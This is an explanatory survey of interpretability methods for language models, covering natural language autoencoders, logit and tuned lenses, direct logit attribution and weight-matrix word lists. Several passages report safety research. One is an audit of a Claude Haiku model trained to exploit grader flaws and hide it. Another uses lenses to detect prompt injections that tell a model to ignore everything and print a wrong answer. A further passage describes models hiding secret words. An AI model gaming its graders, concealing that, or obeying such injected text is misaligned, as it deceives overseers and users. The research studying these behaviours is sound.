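A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has an encoder and a decoder, like an SAE, but it passes a few short paragraphs of English between them instead of a list of feature strengths. It needs no labels, because it is trained on whether the state can be rebuilt from that description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed NLAs at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

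The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, takes z as input and outputs a vector ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. Because the verbalizer samples its words, researchers can't backpropagate the error through the text, so they train it with reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same state, and descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions receive higher rewards.

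The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean state. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the state. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained plain copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then fine-tuned both halves on these guesses. This fine-tuning alone gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that initial style.

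In five tests with known answers, such as identifying a user's occupation from clues in the conversation, scores rose over training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. The researchers note that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests can be used to compare NLAs with one another but don't show that NLAs have an advantage over reading the text.

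Bazzani and Mossing (2026) included that comparison in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. They gave Qwen either the text itself or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own states while reading the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, so the NLA brought out information that Qwen had but could not report when asked. That information was still in the text, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 inferred it from the text much more accurately than Qwen did.

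Anthropic's most ambitious test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that grades its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. A fictional academic study in its training data described the flaws. The auditor, another Claude model, had to discover that Haiku was knowingly exploiting documented flaws. With an NLA, auditors could do this without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The result is impressive, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained information from the fictional study. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights instead of the state it was given.

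### What a description adds and what it loses

A description can express phrases, relations and negation. For example, one NLA description of Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that even numbers were rewarded and that the model had not yet committed to an odd or an even answer, information that a ranking of single tokens could not convey.

An NLA's description lacks parts that a reader can check separately. In the toy model from the first section, the state (2, 1) equals 2 × dog + 1 × car, which a reader can verify term by term. If an NLA described the same state as "a dog, possibly near a car", the reconstructor would turn the whole phrase into a vector through many nonlinear steps. "Dog" would have no fixed direction or weight, and its effect would depend on the words around it. The FVE applies to the entire description. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes a middle route by giving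 each candidate phrase its own direction and comparing that direction with the state.

The closest thing to a term-by-term check is to delete one claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this, deleting true claims about the input text hurt more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. False claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details. For example, the NLA correctly described a text as being about Korean historical records but named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several token positions were also more reliable.

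### When the verbalizer supplies the content

A verbalizer can describe a hidden state correctly without learning the answer from it. It may recover the input text from the state and answer from that, or it may rely on its own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested both possibilities. On a standard set of factual questions, a LatentQA verbalizer based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and so did the same model given only the text and the question, without hidden states. A Mistral model averaged 68% with only the text and the question, against 61% as a verbalizer.

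They then fine-tuned a target on facts about the attributes of invented people. The target learned the facts, but LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero at reading them from its states. In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned the facts and the target had not. An accurate verbalizer should have scored zero, but LatentQA scored 12–45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes scored 24–50%. Lucky guesses may explain part of these scores, because the verbalizer's training data had at most ten values per attribute. Still, the two experiments together are good evidence that a verbalizer can output facts it learned itself as if it had read them from the target.

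Later tests use facts stored in the target's weights that the verbalizer can't get from the input text or its general knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the invented-people test, with real foods and sports assigned at random. Their oracles scored about 14% on open models, where an untrained verbalizer scored 5%, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but they show that the oracles read some information from the states.

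The secret-word models allow a cleaner test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave identical text to three versions of a model, each hiding a different word, and described their states with an NLA trained only on the original model. Across four such sets of models, the descriptions included the right word at 14–27% of positions. Recovering the input can't explain this, because all three versions in a set received the same text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's states from the fine-tuned model's and had an NLA describe the difference, which also revealed the secret word for most models.

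Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the state, not that the description is true. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "a text about Paris" whenever the text was about dogs. The reconstructor could learn to reconstruct the dog state from "Paris", and the FVE would be high even though every description was false.

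In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started an NLA on entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's sensible guesses. This NLA reconstructed states nearly as well as a normal one, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. But this doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false statement also keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

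More training doesn't necessarily help either. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims for the last 50 steps made the descriptions more accurate, but using that reward throughout training made them vague.

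Interventions test whether the information in a description affects the target model's output. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an NLA description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description's rabbit references to mouse references, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to Claude's state at the line break. When the added vector was strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

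That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even numbers, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector, Claude gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result shows the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. Their reading fits the evidence better, since the edit would have the same effect in all three cases.

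A description that captured why a model gave an answer should also help predict when the answer would change. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could predict how a model would respond to changes in its prompt. For both target models, the agents never predicted better with access to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE than with the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances, in which case a better verbalizer would not help.

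## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens turn a hidden state into word scores?

A lens uses a fixed formula to map the hidden state at an intermediate layer to one score per vocabulary token. The logit lens takes its whole formula from the model and needs no training, while the tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. A verbalizer can mix its own knowledge into its description of a hidden state, but a lens leaves less room for this because it doesn't use a second model to write text.

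### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and its unembedding matrix, W_U, to the hidden state h_ℓ from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)).

To see what this leaves out, let F_k be everything that layer k adds to the residual stream. The model's real logits are

W_U · norm(h_ℓ + F_{ℓ+1} + … + F_L),

where L is the last layer. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out, the logit lens sets all the F terms to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. At the last layer there is nothing to leave out, so the lens returns the model's own output.

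Suppose the toy model from the first section, which has no normalization, reaches its final state (2, 1) in three steps. The starting vector is (0, 0.4), an attention block adds (1.5, 0), and an MLP adds (0.5, 0.6). The logit lens gives these scores along the way:

| State | dog | cat | car | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.4 | car |
| After attention: (1.5, 0.4) | 1.5 | 1.44 | 0.4 | dog |
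| After the MLP: (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | cat |

The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work in a real model, because W_U receives only final states during training. The method's inventor, who writes as nostalgebraist, addressed this in a 2020 LessWrong post, *interpreting GPT*. A model could make the same predictions as GPT-2 but rotate its states differently at every layer, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

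Residual connections make it unlikely that a model's layers use very different coordinates. Because each layer only adds to the stream, it can leave information in place by adding nothing to it, while rotating that information requires a large change. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. Both favor similar coordinates throughout the model. But neither guarantees them, and only the last layers have to line up with W_U, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) observe in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

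In GPT-2, the readings did make sense. nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest version, which has 48 layers, as the model processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses that gradually converged on the final prediction. After "an aut", for example, the top continuation at one intermediate layer was "oreceptor", while the final prediction was "oregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top.

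GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so at the start the lens returns the input token. The input words disappeared from the top of the list almost immediately. After one layer, the scores already looked more like the final output than like the input.

This made copying hard to explain. When a text ended with a second "when people say", GPT-2 correctly predicted a repeat of the rare word "plasma", but "plasma" reached the top only in the last few layers. In an addendum, nostalgebraist found that the first "plasma" had kept an unusually high rank at its own position, where later layers could retrieve it. A list of the top words at the final position would not have shown this. In the post, nostalgebraist also warns that hidden states probably contain other information that token scores can't show.

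### Direct logit attribution

In the table above, the score of "cat" rises from 0.24 to 1.44 and then to 2.2. The attention block therefore contributed 1.2 and the MLP 0.76. Direct logit attribution computes such contributions for real models.

Let c_1 to c_n be the starting vector and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, which add up to the final state h_L. A common form of normalization, RMSNorm, divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates, σ(h_L), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If γ is the list of these weights, ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication and w_y is the unembedding row of word y, then

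logit of y = w_y · (γ ⊙ h_L) / σ(h_L) = the sum, over all i, of w_y · (γ ⊙ c_i) / σ(h_L).

The second step works because the inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products. Each term is one component's share of the logit. The catch is that σ(h_L) depends on all the components together, so the method keeps it fixed at the value it had when the model processed the text. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls this a fixed-scale approximation. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which is a linear step and causes no trouble.)

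One can split the shares further, by attention head and by MLP neuron. Elhage and colleagues show that an attention block's output is the sum of the outputs of its heads, the parallel units that each move information between positions. An MLP's output is a constant plus the sum, over its neurons, of each neuron's activation a_j times its fixed output vector v_j. Neuron j's share is therefore a_j × w_y · (γ ⊙ v_j) / σ(h_L).

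*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used this method to study why models sometimes say a word that the prompt forbids. In the late layers, the MLPs raised the forbidden word's logit and attention lowered it. The MLPs raised it more when the model wrongly said the word (+12.4) than when the model avoided it (+9.7), and attention lowered it less (−0.8 versus −1.2). Without the prohibition, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups of prompts.

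Direct logit attribution splits a score by component; it does not split a state by meaning. In the toy model, the attention block added (1.5, 0), a pure multiple of the "dog" direction. Because the "dog" and "cat" rows overlap, the block still receives 1.2 of the 2.2 points for "cat", more than any other component. Someone who looked only at the "cat" score could mistakenly conclude that the block had written something about cats.

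A component's share of a logit also differs from how much the logit would change if the component were removed. Suppose the toy model did divide its final state by the root mean square, which is 1.58 for (2, 1). The attention block's share of the "cat" logit would be 1.2 / 1.58 = 0.76. But removing the block's output leaves (0.5, 1), whose root mean square is 0.79. Dividing by this smaller number offsets most of the loss, so the logit falls by only 0.13, from 1.39 to 1.26.

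Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. When they replaced the varying scale with a constant and fine-tuned the model to adapt, the gap disappeared and the model predicted text almost as well as before.

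Even the true direct effect covers only the direct path from a component to the output. If an early head writes something that a later head erases, the early head gets a positive share and the later one a negative share, even though the model was never going to output the word. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently removed what earlier heads had written, and showed that the method gives misleading results there. The method can also miss a very important component if it supplies information that later layers use but adds nothing to the final score itself.

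The shares also add up only as logits. The softmax is nonlinear, so raising a word's logit by one point can change its probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on the other scores. *IG-Lens* (2026) instead computes shares that add up as probabilities, by summing small changes along a path through the hidden states.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens works much less well on some other models. nostalgebraist found in 2021 that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo family. Belrose and colleagues report similar problems with BLOOM and OPT 125M, where the top word in more than half the layers was often the input token instead of a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readings made no sense before layer 21.

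Logit lens readings can look sensible and still be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged each word's probability over many texts and compared the averages from the lens with those from the final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits. So when a word rises through the layers under the logit lens, the rise may come from the lens's bias rather than the particular text.

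Belrose and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, in which case setting their contribution to zero is a poor choice. They therefore replaced the zero with a learned vector b_ℓ. Hidden states also drift, meaning that the pattern of variation across their coordinates changes from layer to layer. To correct for this, they added a learned matrix A_ℓ that converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer. The result is the tuned lens:

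tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

They call the pair A_ℓ and b_ℓ the layer's translator. Training adjusts only the translators and leaves the model unchanged. If P is the model's final distribution for some text and Q is the lens's distribution, training minimizes the average of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all words v, of P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)),

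which is zero only when the two are the same. The target is the model's own output, so nobody has to label any data. The translator also gains nothing from learning facts that the model lacks, which reduces the problem that Hewitt and Liang identified in probes.

In the toy model, b = (0.5, 0.6) would turn the state after attention into exactly (2, 1) without a matrix. But the same translator is used for every text, and the MLP adds a different vector each time, so training can only find the linear correction that works best on average.

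The matrix also changes the direction that corresponds to each word. Ignoring normalization, the tuned lens scores word y as w_y · (A_ℓ h_ℓ) plus a constant, which equals (A_ℓᵀ w_y) · h_ℓ plus the same constant. So the direction for word y at layer ℓ is A_ℓᵀ w_y, while the logit lens uses w_y at every layer.

The 2023 experiments covered models with up to 20 billion parameters from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families. The main measure was perplexity, which is lower when the lens assigns more probability to the actual next word. The tuned lens had consistently lower perplexity than the logit lens, was much less biased, and gave readable predictions for the models where the logit lens had failed. Causal experiments also suggested that the directions the tuned lens relies on are ones that influence the model's own predictions.

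A translator trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest drop in performance. On chat data, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well for Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. This helps researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input to hijack a model. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some of which came with an instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the answers' probabilities at every layer and ran standard outlier detectors on them. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most tasks. But a simpler method that measured how unusual the hidden state was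 at one middle layer did just as well on those five tasks and better on two others. The results suggest that the tuned lens preserves useful information, without establishing that translating states into words helps with detection.

### Newer and larger models

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*) used tuned lenses to examine how predictions develop in four open models, the largest being Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top words were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Around 80% of these early top words changed before the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, function words such as "the" first reached the top around layer 5 on average, while content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) did so closer to layer 20.

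Gupta and colleagues conclude that models start with statistical guesses and then refine them. The logit lens shows almost the opposite in early layers, with rare tokens dominating, but they attribute this to the lens failing to decode those layers. They also retrained a tuned lens so that the word "the" had a thousand times less influence on training. "The" was still one of the most common top words in early layers, so its dominance is not simply due to its frequency in the training data.

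The tuned lens may instead produce common words because the early state contains almost no information about the next word, an explanation that is harder to rule out. Favoring common words is then the best way to match the final output on average, so the lens would produce them whether or not the model had made a prediction. If the lens outputs "the" for an early state, it is safer to conclude that the state contains little that helps predict the next word than that the model is predicting "the".

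Their results on multiple-choice questions have better support. In the first half of the network, the valid answers (such as A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the list, and later layers selected among them. To check this without a lens, the researchers copied a hidden state from a sentiment question into the model while it was answering a question with lettered answers. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state into an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it into a later one. The layer where the answers switched matched the tuned lens's estimate in three of the four models.

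Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, found an even sharper transition with the logit lens in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. On one set of commonsense questions, the accuracy of a Qwen model's logit lens readings jumped from 26%, about chance, to 87% at layer 25, and the final accuracy was 86%. They interpret this as the layer where the model selects its answer. It could also be the layer where an existing answer first lines up with the unembedding matrix, and the logit lens alone can't distinguish between the two.

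The choice of lens doesn't always change the conclusion. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can help explain closed ones, repeated a logit lens analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign that the switch made a significant difference.

For very large models, the main obstacle to a tuned lens has been cost. A translator for states with 4,096 dimensions has about 16.8 million parameters, and the number grows with the square of the width. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, introduced OmniLens to reduce this. It restricts the matrix to

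A = I + (α/r) · B · C,

where I is the identity matrix, α is a fixed scale, B has only r columns and C has only r rows. With r = 64, the translator above shrinks to about 0.5 million parameters. OmniLens also saves memory during training by computing the KL terms exactly for the likeliest words and estimating the rest from a random sample.

These savings let Pettyjohn and colleagues train 482 lenses for LLaMA-3.3-70B, covering its attention blocks, MLP blocks and residual stream. They also ran eight training steps on the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, which showed that training can run at that size but didn't produce a usable lens. On GPT-2 Small, the smaller translators matched the model's output slightly less well than full ones (an average KL divergence of 0.600 against 0.543), and early layers were the hardest to match.

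In one of the paper's side experiments, cutting a trained full translator down to rank 64 raised its KL divergence at the final layer by 54%, but a translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full one. The translator trained at rank 64 had learned a different matrix that predicted almost equally well. Since the matrix determines each word's direction, two lenses with nearly the same predictions can assign "dog" different directions in the same layer. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a lens has found *the* "dog" direction.

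With OmniLens, researchers could also compare where a behaviour shows up in a model with where it can be changed. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they measured how often toxic words appeared in the readings from each type of component, then subtracted a toxicity direction there. Editing the MLP outputs reduced toxic output the most, even though toxic words appeared least often in their readings. Toxic words were common in the readings from the MLP inputs, but editing those inputs made the model's output more toxic. Barez and colleagues describe both the logit lens and the tuned lens as primarily decoding tools, and this result is a good reason not to choose where to intervene from lens readings alone.

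### Skipping to the answer

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output distribution at every layer, so it can hide the model's intermediate steps. Suppose a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The model may first compute "heart" and only later "four". In the layer where the state represents the heart, the training target is still the final distribution, with "four" at the top, so a translator that turns signs of "heart" into "four" gets a lower loss than one that outputs "heart".

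According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that the tuned lens's training objective is correlational, not causal, and that the lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps. The translator can use any pattern in the hidden state that predicts the output, including patterns that the model's later layers ignore.

The developers of the Jacobian lens, which uses a state's average effect on the final layer, also tested how well different lenses recover intermediate concepts. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned lens did worse than both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Although the test comes from the developers of a competing method, the objection to the tuned lens doesn't depend on it. The tuned lens's loss function trains it to match the model's final output, so it can learn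 to replace an intermediate concept such as "heart" with the answer "four". The logit lens predicts the output less well, but it isn't trained to make that substitution.

The tuned lens is the better tool for measuring how early a model's output can be predicted, because skipping ahead to that output does no harm there. But skipping ahead is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know whether the model internally represented something that doesn't appear in its output.

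A linear translator also can't reproduce what later MLPs do to a state. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) applied the tuned lens's matrix to each attention head's output before computing that head's share of a logit. This corrects for later attention and normalization as far as a linear map can. But a head still gets a low score if its output favors the answer only after an MLP has transformed it.

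The iLens method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues avoids this limit without any training. It runs the chosen state through the model's own remaining layers but stops it from attending to other positions, so the reading can depend on the text only through that state. On five image tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens had the right concept among its top ten words 54.7% of the time on average, compared with 25.1% for Patchscopes. But iLens also has to scale down the last fifth of the layers, because late layers can push states towards the next word. This suggests that training only partly explains why a lens skips ahead to the model's answer. The later layers produce that answer, so a lens that runs or imitates them will tend to move towards it too.

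## Which words do a model's neurons and weight matrices promote?

To use a lens, a researcher has to run a text through the model and save a hidden state. The model's weights are the same for every text, and many of them form vectors with the same number of dimensions as a hidden state. Multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding matrix gives every word a score without running the model.

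### One word list per neuron

The simplest case is the MLP. Each of its neurons adds its activation a_j times a fixed output vector v_j to the residual stream, and the activation is

a_j = f(k_j · x + b_j).

Here x is the normalized state that enters the MLP, b_j is a constant, f is the nonlinear function, and k_j is the neuron's input vector, which determines how strongly each state activates the neuron. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls the input vectors keys and the output vectors values, because the MLP works somewhat like a memory that compares its input with stored keys and returns a mixture of the matching values.

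If we ignore later layers and normalization, the neuron adds a_j × (w_y · v_j) to the logit of word y, where w_y is the word's unembedding row. Only a_j depends on the text, so the scores w_y · v_j give each neuron a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary, from the words it promotes most to the words it suppresses most.

In the toy model, the MLP added (0.5, 0.6) to the state. Suppose it did so with two neurons:

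| | Output vector | Activation | Effect on "dog" | Effect on "cat" | Effect on "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 2 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Neuron 2 | (−0.6, 0) | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Whole MLP | | | +0.5 | +0.76 | +0.6 |

Neuron 1 mainly promotes "cat". The top word for neuron 2 is "car", but the neuron leaves that word's logit unchanged. It mainly suppresses "dog", which someone reading only the top of its list would miss.

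A negative activation reverses the ranking. In GPT-2, activations can only be slightly negative, but many newer models use gated MLPs, which have an additional matrix, as Zhang and colleagues note. This matrix supplies a second factor for each activation, and the product can be strongly negative, so both ends of the ranking matter.

### What people saw in the lists

Geva and colleagues first checked what activates the neurons. They sampled 160 neurons, ten per layer, from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In layers 1–9, most patterns were superficial, such as sentence beginnings that ended in the same word. Shared topics, such as TV shows,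 were more common in layers 10–16.

The researchers then compared each neuron's output vector with the text that activated the neuron most. They counted a match if the vector's top word was the actual next word in that text. Almost no neurons matched in layers 1–10, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the layers above, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. The test is strict, since a vector that promotes many words on the right topic still fails if its top word is not the exact next word.

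In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) later had people judge the word lists directly. They sampled ten output vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer GPT-2. For each vector, an annotator read the top 30 words, looked for themes that covered at least four of them, and classified each theme as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. For the Wikipedia model, annotators could also classify a theme as names. One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

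As controls, the annotators also read lists for random vectors and for the outputs of whole MLPs. The table gives the share of top words that fit a theme. The figures for neurons and whole MLPs leave out themes of punctuation or very common words such as "the".

| Vector | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector of one neuron | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole MLP | 19.7% | 11.8% |

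These percentages are shares of words, so the first row does not mean that 55% of neurons had a clear meaning. People easily find themes in a list of words, even when the list comes from a random vector. Related words have similar unembedding rows, so a vector that scores "coffee" highly will tend to score "tea" highly too. Still, themes covered more than twice as many of the top words for real output vectors as for random ones. The gap was wider for semantic themes, which covered 24.9% of the top words for GPT-2's neurons and 4% for random vectors.

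The low scores for whole MLPs are a reason to read neurons separately. In the Wikipedia model, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the sum of these neurons was not the top word of any single neuron.

Geva and colleagues also used the lists to reduce toxic output from GPT-2. They picked ten neurons whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed the neurons' activations at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting text, with its perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

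### Input vectors and attention

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to the remaining weights. They take the inner product of a neuron's input vector k with each word's embedding. A high inner product means the word's embedding would activate the neuron strongly. They worked mostly with GPT-2, where a word's embedding is also its unembedding row.

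Interpreting an attention head this way requires pairs of words. Each head has a matrix M that determines what it adds to the current position when it attends to another one. If the other position held only the embedding e_x of word x, the head would add M e_x, and the effect on the logit of word y would be w_y · (M e_x). Computing this for every x and y gives a table of input and output words, and researchers read the pairs with the largest entries. A second matrix, which determines where the head attends, gives a similar table of which words attend to which. In GPT-2 medium, Dar and colleagues found heads whose top pairs concerned gender, geography or parts of words, but they chose these heads by hand from 384.

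The word lists for input vectors are approximate even before considering later layers. If W is the unembedding matrix, W h contains the word scores of a state h. Writing the inner product of an input vector k with h exactly in terms of those scores requires computing k's coordinates with a pseudo-inverse of W, rather than as W k. Dar and colleagues tried this, but the few largest coordinates represented the vector poorly, and the full list of 50,000 words is too long to read. They therefore use W k, whose top entries preserve more of the vector.

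If a neuron promotes the kind of words it responds to, its lists of input and output words should overlap. In about 5% of GPT-2 medium's neurons, at least 15 of the top 100 words were on both lists, and the published examples come from this group. A neuron can respond to one word and promote another, so the low figure is not necessarily a failure.

Better evidence comes from a test that involves no human judgement. Dar and colleagues compared two BERT models, an older type of transformer, that had the same vocabulary but different random starting weights. The trained models had unrelated internal coordinates, so comparing their raw weights matched layers almost at random. Comparing the weights' word scores instead tended to match each layer with the same-numbered layer in the other model. The word scores evidently capture something that both models learned.

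In another experiment, after GPT-2 was fine-tuned to classify movie reviews, the changes in many weights corresponded to words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These words appeared for the matrices that take input from the residual stream, but not for those that add to it. One would expect the opposite if projection onto the output vocabulary worked best for matrices that add to the residual stream.

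### Singular vectors of weight matrices

Neurons are only one way to divide up an MLP, and attention heads have no neurons at all. The singular value decomposition (SVD) divides any matrix M into simple parts:

M = s_1u_1r_1ᵀ + s_2u_2r_2ᵀ + …

When M multiplies a vector x, the i-th part of its singular value decomposition adds u_i to the output, scaled by the singular value s_i times the inner product r_i · x. The r_i are perpendicular to one another, as are the u_i, and the singular values run from largest to smallest. Multiplying a singular vector by the unembedding matrix turns it into a word list, provided the vector has the same number of entries as a hidden state.

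In 2022, researchers examined which words the weight matrices of GPT-2 models promote. One late attention head in GPT-2 medium had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head had a direction with fire-related words at one end and ice-related words at the other. The first direction usually just separated common tokens from rare ones.

The researchers also labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from the MLP input matrix of each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. They counted a direction as coherent if roughly three quarters or more of its top words shared a theme. In the later layers, about 70–80% of the leading directions looked coherent, but in the first five or so layers, most did not. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions per layer in three sizes of GPT-2. Under these labels, the share of coherent directions rose from 40–50% in early layers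 to 80–90% in late ones, though the researchers warned that GPT-3 tended to make up themes. People also found the directions with smaller singular values less coherent, while GPT-3's labels showed little difference.

Random matrices produced no coherent lists, so the themes come from training. But the model may not use each singular vector as a unit. If two singular values are equal, rotating their vectors by any angle within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition, and if the values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can mix the vectors. An SVD also returns only perpendicular directions, and no more of them than the matrix has dimensions. Under superposition, a model would have more features than dimensions, so they couldn't all be perpendicular.

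Reading only the top directions may also miss some of what a model has learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compared the singular values of trained transformers with those expected from random matrices and found signs of learning among both the smallest and the largest values.

Some newer work studies what singular directions do as well as which words they resemble. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses them to study how a single attention head can carry out several independent functions. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* pairs each direction that detects an input pattern with the direction it writes, and measures the pair's direct contribution to GPT-2's predictions. This measurement is more informative than a coherent word list, because a direction can have a coherent list and still hardly affect the output.

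### The unembedding matrix's own directions

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied the SVD to the unembedding matrix itself, which gives the word lists directly. Each r_i is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the matching u_i has one entry per vocabulary token. That entry is the token's score when the hidden state points along r_i, divided by s_i. Miyashita read the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions in three open models.

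Many of these directions described the form or style of text instead of its subject:

| Model | What some of the directions describe |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Punctuation and function words, Chinese characters, software terms, numbers |
| Gemma-2-2B | English spellings with the old long s (ſ), French plural adjectives, adverbs such as "ironically" and "needlessly" |
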